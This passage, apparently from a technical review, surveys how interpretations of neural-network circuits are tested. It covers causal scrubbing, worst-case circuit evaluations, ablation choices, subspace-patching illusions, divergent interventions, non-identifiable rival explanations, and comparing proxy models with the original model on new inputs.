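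In the discussion under their post, Buck Shlegeris suggested evaluating an interpretation on whichever set of permitted swaps makes it look worst. He thought this was equivalent to testing it against an adversary who adds details. Another commenter replied that choosing the single worst swap can be a harsher test, and the two examples confirm this.

In the XOR example, the adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. This forbids the swaps that reduced the model's error on 01 and 11. The model's error on both returns to 1, and the average loss rises to 0.75, which exposes the wrong interpretation. In the offset example, no added detail exposes the wrong interpretation. Swaps are random within any group the adversary chooses, so 1 replaces −1 as often as −1 replaces 1, and the average error stays at 2. A tester who can choose the worst replacement for each item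 would always put 1 in the last place, which raises the average error to 3.

One of the post's authors expected the maximum used in this harsher test to be less smooth than an average and less informative about how wrong an interpretation is. A single odd input could lead the test to reject an interpretation that is right about every other input.

There is also an argument for using averages. A commenter asked why the test did not directly measure how much the model's outputs diverged after the swaps. The reply was that such a measure would penalise an interpretation for leaving out harmless noise. Components of a network can interfere with each other in ways that look random, and someone who wants to know why the model performs well does not need to explain that interference. Redwood Research likewise argues in its appendix that testing the full output distribution would require explaining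 the noise even in an untrained network. One comment describes this part of the appendix as controversial even among its authors.

The reply extends the defence to a rule of thumb that is active on some of the data without changing average performance. This is less convincing, because one reason the reply gives for interpreting a model is to predict how it will generalise, and the rule's effects may cancel out on the evaluation set but not on other data.

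### Three published circuits at their worst

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the full range of results for three well-known circuits in trained models, including the worst results, which an average can hide. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and two of the circuits come from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the name that appears only once.
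- The greater-than circuit completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
- The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

The researchers ran each circuit with resampling ablation, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from a second, "corrupted" input. They compared the circuit's output with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives a token *t* the probability *P*(*t*) and the circuit gives it *Q*(*t*), the divergence is the sum of *P*(*t*) × log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)) over all tokens. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 5 (in natural logarithms) means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7 per cent.

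For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. They also ran a milder version in which the two inputs matched in the way the circuits' discoverers had intended. For the indirect-object task, this meant that both sentences mentioned the same place and object.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
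|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The worst pair for the indirect-object circuit used the sentence about Tiffany and Sean. The full model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the other four involved a basketball, and the dataset contains only eight objects, so this is weak evidence.

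Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not occur in the function it was supposed to complete. The greater-than circuit performed much better, and its top prediction matched the full model's even on its ten worst pairs.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing on the grounds that the published account of the indirect-object circuit gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them should be harmless. That is the logic of causal scrubbing, and it is fair to hold an interpretation to what it implies. Still, the free pairing gives the model activations from two unrelated scenes at once, and "them" may partly be a response to the mixture. The matched pairs are less open to this objection, and the circuit still failed on some of them. For a sentence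 in which Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, the model answered "Stephen" and the circuit confidently answered "Jacob".

The average divergence of 0.59 doesn't reveal such cases, since the worst one is more than 15 standard deviations above it. These failures occur on the task's own template, with ordinary names and objects. The maximum is only the worst case the researchers sampled, and others could be worse. For the free pairing, a million pairs is also a less thorough sample than it sounds, because each input appears in a thousand of them.

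### Stricter standards for six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies three demanding standards to the same three circuits, plus an induction circuit and two synthetic circuits from models compiled from known programs.

- Equivalence: on a random item, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
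- Independence: after a tester knocks out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, measure the effect of removing one of its connections, and check whether removing any of the circuit's own connections matters as little.

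| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than circuit therefore did well in one study and badly in the other. It reproduces the model's preferred answers even in bad cases, but about half of its connections can be removed without reducing its faithfulness. For the indirect-object circuit, the share is about 20 per cent. This surplus may not matter to someone who only needs to know which parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but it undermines a claim that every listed part has a function.

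All four discovered circuits were far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, for instance, were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one. The equivalence test can also miss effects that cancel out, because it compares how often the circuit outperforms the full model with how often the reverse happens, and in the offset example the swaps help exactly as often as they harm.

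Shi and colleagues ablated circuits by replacing their activations with those from a similar input that had a few key words changed. Knocking out the indirect-object or greater-than circuit this way did more damage than knocking out the entire model, which did not happen with zero ablation. This is probably because replacing every activation just produces the model's normal answer to the other input, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes activations from two inputs. The researchers concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit by.

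### What to put in place of an ablated activation

An ablation must replace the activation it removes, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Redwood Research prefers resampled activations to zeros or averages.

The zeros or averages used to replace a component's output may be values that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and on four inputs these are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), which doesn't occur on any of the inputs. The rest of the model wasn't trained to handle this value, so it may not respond sensibly to it.

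The effect on measured performance can then be arbitrary. Redwood's example is a model that predicts a number and happens to give higher answers when an unimportant component is set to its average value. Ablating that component appears to do harm on data where the model usually guesses too high, and appears to help where it usually guesses too low.

Constant values also remove variation that the model may rely on. Suppose a model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is switched off, a third module, M3, takes over and does almost as well. To check the false claim that M2 is irrelevant, a tester sets its output to zero, which is also its average. M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and the claim appears to be confirmed. With resampling, M2 instead outputs a normal-looking value that belongs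 to another input. M3 stays inactive and performance falls, which shows that M2 matters.

Resampling fixes this problem because each value it inserts comes from a real input, but the combination of values may still be new to the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such new combinations are almost unavoidable when a tester swaps individual numbers within an activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Swaps are certain to stay within the region of natural activations only if every natural value of each number can occur with every natural value of the others. If the region is convex, this means it must be a box aligned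 with the axes.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Many researchers think that models represent features as directions in the space of activations, and not as single neurons or whole components. A tester can therefore swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p*A and *p*B are the amounts of it in the activations on inputs A and B, the patched activation on B is

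act_B + (*p*A − *p*B)**v**.

Even if B then gets the answer that belongs to A, **v** may not carry the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units. The units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning that its value is always the same (here 0) in normal use.

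Patching from the input 5 into the input 3 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the input had been changed to 5. The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant unit, which affects the output. Patching either unit alone would have left the output at 3.

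The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names to ignore, and that later heads use this signal. Makelov and colleagues searched for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They applied DAS to the layer 8 MLP, a block of neurons between the two groups of heads that apparently plays little part in the task, and to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

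| What the patch replaces | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100 per cent would make the two names equally likely, and a negative figure means that the patch helped the model get the right answer. The model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. A 46.7 per cent fall reduces this to about 6 times, which is why few answers change. Makelov and colleagues still consider it a large effect, because several components usually share a signal.

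But patching the whole layer, which includes this direction, has no such effect. The disconnected part of the direction also has no effect of its own, yet removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect. An MLP layer can contain many such directions. This one has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later.

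To check for the illusion, a tester can remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. If the effect survives, as it largely did for the residual stream (127.5 per cent in the table), that counts against an illusion. The tester can also check whether the remaining part varies across normal inputs or is dormant.

Calling this an "illusion" is debatable, because one could instead say that the layer contains two opposing copies of the signal, which normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues point out that in the three-unit network, whether a direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argue, however, that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components. Their results also suggest that, if the alternative description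 were right, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a cancelling pair, which they find implausible.

Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in factual recall, where it may explain why editing a layer's parameters can change a fact that the model recalls even when the layer does not seem to store that fact. They say the edit may create a new pathway instead of changing the old one.

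### When an unnatural state matters

Grant and colleagues treat this illusion as one case of a wider problem they call divergence, in which an intervention produces activations outside the model's natural distribution. They checked three common methods on Llama language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method adds the average difference between two conditions, one rebuilds activations from a dictionary of learned features, and the third is a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not show that the methods, or the findings made with them, are wrong.

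The same divergence can be harmless for one interpretation and misleading for another. If a change to an activation leaves the output the same for every input in question, it doesn't affect a claim about what the later layers compute as a whole, but it could still affect a claim about one of the steps inside those layers.

It becomes pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B. It has three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network answers A if the sum of their outputs is above 0. The third unit always outputs 0 on natural activations of either class.

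| | Activation | Outputs of the three units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

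The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and this changes both B cases to A. A tester who looked only at the answers would count two successes. Case 2 changes through the first unit, which natural A inputs also use. Case 1 changes only through the third unit, so it is not evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

As confirmation, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations and find that the answer no longer changes to A. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a point between natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network does not classify it as A.

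Divergence can also have consequences that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing context to the network. After the case 1 patch, the network switches from answering A to answering C when the context value rises above 0.75. Without the patch, it never answers C unless the value exceeds 1.25. A tester who used only context values below 0.75 would record a success. The researchers call this a dormant behavioural change and note that ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

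### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods such as DAS that learn where to intervene. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value *u* and another has the value *w*. The tester collects natural activations from inputs that have both values and averages them. Training then penalises patched activations that are far from this average or point in a different direction, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

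On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. The researchers also tried a version of the penalty restricted to the directions that carry the variables, on artificial data with ten classes. They measured divergence as the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was about the same, at 99.7 and 99.9 per cent.

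They then trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on a group with different spacing. The penalty improved accuracy on the new group, and across 30 training runs divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that accuracy. But the slope was shallow, and reducing divergence by 0.025, about the size of the reduction above, would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a simple setting and does not show that the penalty removes hidden pathways. The target is an average, so it can itself be unnatural when the natural activations form separate groups, as the A activations do in the small network.

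Grant and colleagues say that their penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that they have no general way to tell the two apart. They offer an approximate check, which estimates the natural region around a patched activation from its nearest natural neighbours, isolates the part of the patch that falls outside the region, and adds that part to the activations on a range of other inputs. If no output changes, the check classifies the divergence as harmless. It can miss a dormant change if none of those inputs has the context that would trigger it. They recommend reporting how much divergence any intervention causes and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

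## Searching for rival interpretations that fit the same evidence

Even a careful intervention shows only whether one interpretation passes, and another might have passed too. When the evidence fits several interpretations equally well, researchers call the right one non-identifiable. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) borrow the vocabulary of causal inference to describe this problem. Interpretations that cannot be told apart with the available evidence form an equivalence class, and the evidence can at best narrow the choice to that class. Suppose a layer's activations predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal, and researchers cannot tell which from observation alone.

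### Three kinds of rival in one small network

Rival interpretations can differ on which components matter, what algorithm those components carry out, or where in the activations a given algorithm's variables are located. The first two kinds of difference appear in a network small enough to check by hand, which computes the XOR of two bits. Each of its four hidden units, U1 to U4, outputs 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 when U1 − U2 + U3 + U4 is above 0.5.

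| Input | U1: at least one bit is 1 | U2: both are 1 | U3: only the first is 1 | U4: only the second is 1 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a tester looks for circuits by keeping a subset of the hidden units and setting the rest to zero. Of the 16 subsets, six give the right answer on all four inputs. The two smallest, {U1, U2} and {U3, U4}, share no units, so choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates.

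One circuit can also fit several algorithms. The pair {U1, U2} might output 1 when U1 is on and U2 is off, or when exactly one of them is on. These rules disagree only if U1 is off and U2 is on, and no input produces that state, because U2 is on only when both bits are 1 and U1 is on whenever at least one is.

The third kind of rival proposes the same algorithm but locates it in a different layer. Suppose the network has one layer that computes the answer and another that copies it. A tester looking for the variable "the bits differ" can swap activations between inputs at either layer and get the same results.

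### Exhaustive searches of trained networks

Hand-built examples show that rival interpretations can exist, but not whether they arise in trained networks. To test this, researchers trained very small multi-layer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers, without attention) on simple tasks such as Boolean functions. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation in terms of logic gates and check each against the field's usual criteria.

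They started from the network and asked whether only one circuit reproduces its behaviour, and whether that circuit can be read as logic gates in only one way. They also started from the algorithm and asked whether only one algorithm passes the swap tests of causal abstraction, and whether it fits only one part of the activations. They found several answers to each question. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* concludes from this that the source of such a network's behaviour is non-identifiable.

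A function of two bits has only four inputs, so many rival interpretations can fit all of them. The number found in networks that compute such functions is therefore a poor guide to the number in a language model. A larger task has more inputs to test on, which can rule out rivals, but a larger model also has more components to build them from.

In later experiments, researchers tried to choose between interpretations that fit the evidence equally well. They trained a perceptron with two small hidden layers on XOR and tested every subcircuit. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these sets were not contained in one another. Each set also had variants with different connections, some with the same number of connections arranged differently.

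Two leading candidates stayed tied when the researchers added noise to the inputs, and again when they used scaled inputs such as (0, 10). In a second network, trained without noise, the tests separated the candidates but ranked them differently, with one more robust to noise and another better on scaled inputs. On some noisy inputs, a few subcircuits even outperformed the full network they were meant to explain.

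Directly changing activations helped distinguish the candidate subcircuits only in some cases. When the researchers set neurons shared by the subcircuit and the full network to ordinary values, one candidate predicted the full network's response slightly better than the others. Extreme values didn't widen the gap, and most subcircuits passed, probably because these neurons apply tanh, which flattens out near 1. A neuron that receives 1 outputs 0.76 and one that receives 2 outputs 0.96, but neurons that receive 10 and 20 both output 1 to seven decimal places, so differences between subcircuits disappear. Extreme values in neurons outside the subcircuits had the opposite problem, making every candidate fail.

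The most useful test combined two ordinary inputs. The researchers ran the network on both, then gave the candidate subcircuit its activations from one input and the rest of the network its activations from the other. Several candidates scored perfectly on whether the subcircuit's own activations could restore or destroy the original answer. A single candidate scored highest on whether the rest of the network could do so without the subcircuit, but all variants of that candidate with different connections had the same scores.

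Either of the pairs {U1, U2} and {U3, U4} is enough for the network to answer correctly when the other is set to zero. But if a tester keeps one pair and uses resampling ablation on the other, the network answers wrongly a quarter of the time, whenever the real bits match and the resampled ones differ. Neither pair is therefore a complete account of the network, since the answer also depends on the other pair's values.

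### Readable circuits that the model does not use

People often prefer the rival interpretation that is easiest to read. Some researchers try to make that choice safer by training transformers in which nearly all the parameters are zero, so that few components interact. They then prune the model, removing components while it still performs a narrow task, and read the circuit that remains. A 2026 replication confirmed that this usually gives smaller circuits than pruning an ordinary model does, and that the circuits look interpretable. It also found several signs that the circuits misdescribe the model.

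One check tested a pruning procedure on a task the model had no reason to learn. After an opening such as "when Leo laughed," the right continuation is "he", but the researcher used pruning to look for a circuit that would continue with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. It found one with about 30 nodes and an average loss below 0.05, equivalent to giving these meaningless answers a probability of about 95 per cent. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning can find a compact circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it can also find a false explanation of a real behaviour.

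The pruned circuits also differed internally from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every word and still retrieved the name, because its only remaining inputs came from nodes that respond to names. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.

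Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the model's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer, on a stated distribution of data. The pruned circuits did well by the first standard and badly by the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure. If they are right, rival interpretations reflect limited evidence rather than the lack of a correct answer, but a tester with limited evidence must still choose between them.

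The clearest failure involved prompts with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose correctly either by matching the first name or by giving the opposite pronoun to the second. The researcher ran the pruning from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss. On prompts where both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, as expected if they used the second rule. The full model was right about 81 per cent of the time, so it cannot have relied mainly on that rule.

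This shows a flaw in the pruning procedure, not in the idea of training with few parameters. The researcher had also removed components by setting them to zero instead of to their average values. This gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. One suggested remedy is to remove different subsets of the components outside the circuit, chosen at random or to make the circuit fail, so that the circuit can't depend on one particular combination of removals. In the XOR network, {U3, U4} would fail this test because it gives the wrong answer for input 11 when U1 is left in without U2. {U1, U2} would pass because it works with any combination of the other two components.

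### Maps that fit any algorithm

The swap tests of causal abstraction need a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network if the map can be any reversible function.

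- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The XOR task shows why such a map carries so little information. Take an algorithm that first computes *V*, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and *V* is 0. The map splits each activation into two parts, *V* and a label *R* that identifies the input. There are eight combinations of *V* and *R*, but real inputs produce only four of them. A tester who runs the network on 11 and swaps in *V* from 00 gets *V* = 0 with *R* = 11, which no real input produces. The algorithm outputs 1 for this combination. An unrestricted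 map can translate the combination into an unused activation from which the network also outputs 1, and can find similar matches for the other three combinations that real inputs never produce. The swap test then succeeds whether or not the network computes *V*.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can fail in real models. They prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map from limited data, so they tried to learn some maps.

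They measured success by the share of swaps after which the network gave the algorithm's answer. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps worked in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third, which would suggest that the relevant variables are in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also achieved more than 80 per cent on untrained networks with random parameters.

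In the other task, language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to choose the right name in indirect-object sentences. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it nearly perfectly throughout training. That map's score therefore cannot show what the model learned.

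Sutter and colleagues partly agree with the objection that the maps overfit, and they describe the construction in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it failed. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check. An ordinary held-out set was not enough, because the maps did well on new sentences that reused names from training. In practice, not every algorithm could be fitted. One that copies the first vector before computing the answer stayed near 50 per cent even with non-linear maps, and the researchers attribute this to the maps being too small.

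Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem does not cover. In the name task, linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own. This is some evidence for the restriction, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and researchers have found features that seem not to be stored that way. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear maps, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed with the direction that worked through a dormant pathway. The recommendation is to decide case by case and, where there is no good reason to expect linear storage, to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. Those who train small classifiers to read information out of activations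 had the same argument years earlier and did not resolve it.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Rival interpretations also arise when different teams study similar models. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues examined small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group, such as the set of all rearrangements of five objects, where multiplying means doing one rearrangement after another. In their account, the network turns rearrangements into matrices and multiplies them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of task and described an algorithm based on cosets, which are certain families of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4.

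The simplest case shows how two such accounts can both look right. The matrix method represents a rearrangement of five objects as a matrix *M* with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if the rearrangement moves object *j* to place *i*, and zeros elsewhere. To score a candidate answer *c* for the product *ab*, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of *M*(*ab*)*M*(*c*)⁻¹. This equals the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, and it reaches 5 only if *c* = *ab*. The rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4 form a coset, and counting the cosets of this kind that contain both *ab* and *c* gives the same number. For example, if *ab* exchanges the first two objects and *c* leaves everything in place, both methods give a score of 3.

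The two methods give the same outputs and differ only in how they compute them, so outputs can't settle the disagreement. Both accounts may also be incomplete. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later found structure in these networks that neither team had described, and offered a more complete account as a step towards unifying the two. It is not reassuring that careful researchers disagreed about networks with one hidden layer performing a fully specified mathematical task, group multiplication.

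### Separating the rivals

A tester can make the search for rivals part of the test.

1. List the rivals. Rerunning the discovery method from other random starting points is a cheap way to generate them, and so is asking what simpler rule would also fit the data. Running the method on an untrained model or a meaningless task shows how easily it produces false ones.
2. Find an input or an intervention on which the rivals predict different results, and write the predictions down.
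3. Run it.
4. Report which rivals survive, including any that no available test can separate.

Suppose there are three rival interpretations of the XOR network: the answer depends only on U1 and U2, it depends only on U3 and U4, or either pair is enough. All three predict the same answers on the ordinary inputs, but their predictions differ if the tester runs the network on the input 10 and sets one pair to zero.

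| | Answer with U1 and U2 at zero | Answer with U3 and U4 at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Only U1 and U2 matter | 0 | 1 |
| Only U3 and U4 matter | 1 | 0 |
| Either pair is enough | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

Only the third survives. Distinguishing the two readings of the first pair takes another intervention. On input 00, the reading "exactly one of U1 and U2 is on" predicts that switching U2 on will change the answer to 1. The answer stays at 0, as the reading "U1 is on and U2 is off" predicts.

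The procedure can only reject rivals that someone has thought of. In a tiny network a search can cover them all, but in a language model the list is always incomplete, so if only one interpretation remains, that may just be because the list was short. New inputs could separate the rivals for the two-name prompts, but the XOR rivals required an intervention because there were no new inputs to try. However, switching U2 on without U1 is a case of the divergence that Grant and colleagues warn about.

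### Which rivals are worth separating

Some of these differences may not matter. If U1 at 1 means "at least one bit is 1" under one interpretation, and U1 at 0 means "neither bit is 1" under another, the two make the same predictions everywhere, so it is neither possible nor necessary to test which is right. Even the two readings of the first pair agree on every possible input, so someone who only wants correct answers can ignore the difference.

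But the choice between the two readings matters to someone who plans to edit the network. Suppose an engineer removes U1. On input 11, U2 is on and U1 is now off, so the answer should be 1 under one reading and 0 under the other. Joshi and colleagues say more generally that sorting inputs into two classes requires less precise identification than steering a model does, and that editing a single fact requires the most. Researchers need to tell two rival interpretations apart if their predictions differ for an input the model will receive in use or for a change someone intends to make. The difference between the two pronoun rules would matter to users, since people do write sentences about two women.

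A stronger version of the reply holds that interpretability should be judged by success on practical tasks, whether or not it recovers a unique mechanism. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. That seems right for claims about new conditions, but the practical result may be enough for a claim limited to the conditions tested.

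A report's wording should therefore depend on the kind of evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the one refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
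| On one prompt where an attack succeeded, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that run | It would work on other prompts |

They consider the third kind of evidence very hard to obtain, even though anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count such exact repeatability among the field's advantages. Rerunning shows what a specific numerical change does, but it is harder to determine whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful. Many different changes to the activations could count as recognising it, and they may lead to different answers, so someone has to specify which change is meant and what stays fixed.

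In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording rather than false findings. Describing an ablation result as "a circuit whose removal reduced refusals on these prompts", rather than "the circuit for refusal", avoids implying that the experiment excluded every rival interpretation.

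## Comparing the interpretation with the model on new kinds of input

The two pronoun rules gave the same answers until someone tried sentences about two women. Testing an interpretation in the same way requires a proxy model, which is a simplified version of the original model that can be run on new inputs and that people can read and compare with the original. It can be a circuit with everything else ablated, a model with some of its activations compressed, or an ordinary program written from the interpretation. The test has four steps.

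1. Build the proxy from the training data or the evaluation set.
2. Freeze it. Anyone who adjusts it after seeing the new inputs has fitted it to them, and needs further inputs to test it.
3. Choose inputs that differ from the evaluation set in a known way.
4. Run the proxy and the model on each kind of input, and count how often their outputs match.

### Scoring against the model's own output

This test compares the proxy's outputs with the model's outputs, whether or not the model is correct. Suppose the model and the proxy each get 75 per cent of the new inputs right. They may give the same wrong answers on the same quarter of the inputs and agree everywhere, or they may fail on different quarters and agree only half the time. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how often they agree. A proxy that gives the right answer where the model is wrong predicts the model's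 mistakes poorly.

Published circuits often give the right answer where the model gives a wrong one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of circuits for the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small's choice between the two names. With everything outside the circuit set to average values, the hand-built circuit and three automatically discovered ones matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's correct choices, but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. An overall agreement rate would hide this difference. One of their test sets had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that matched none of these errors would lose less than one percentage point of agreement.

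Circuits match a model's errors less often than its correct answers, partly because errors tend to be close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit from a Llama model matched 80.0 per cent of correct choices and 54.9 per cent of errors, but only 46.7 per cent of the correct choices that were as close as the errors. On the indirect-object task, the circuits still did worse on errors than on equally close correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also restored some attention heads that the hand-built circuit omits, at 63 combinations of head and position. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Many of the missing errors therefore came from parts of the model that the interpretation had left out.

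All these prompts came from the task's usual templates. Models usually make more errors on new kinds of input, so it matters more there whether the interpretation is scored against the model's outputs or the correct answers.

### Brackets nested deeper than in training

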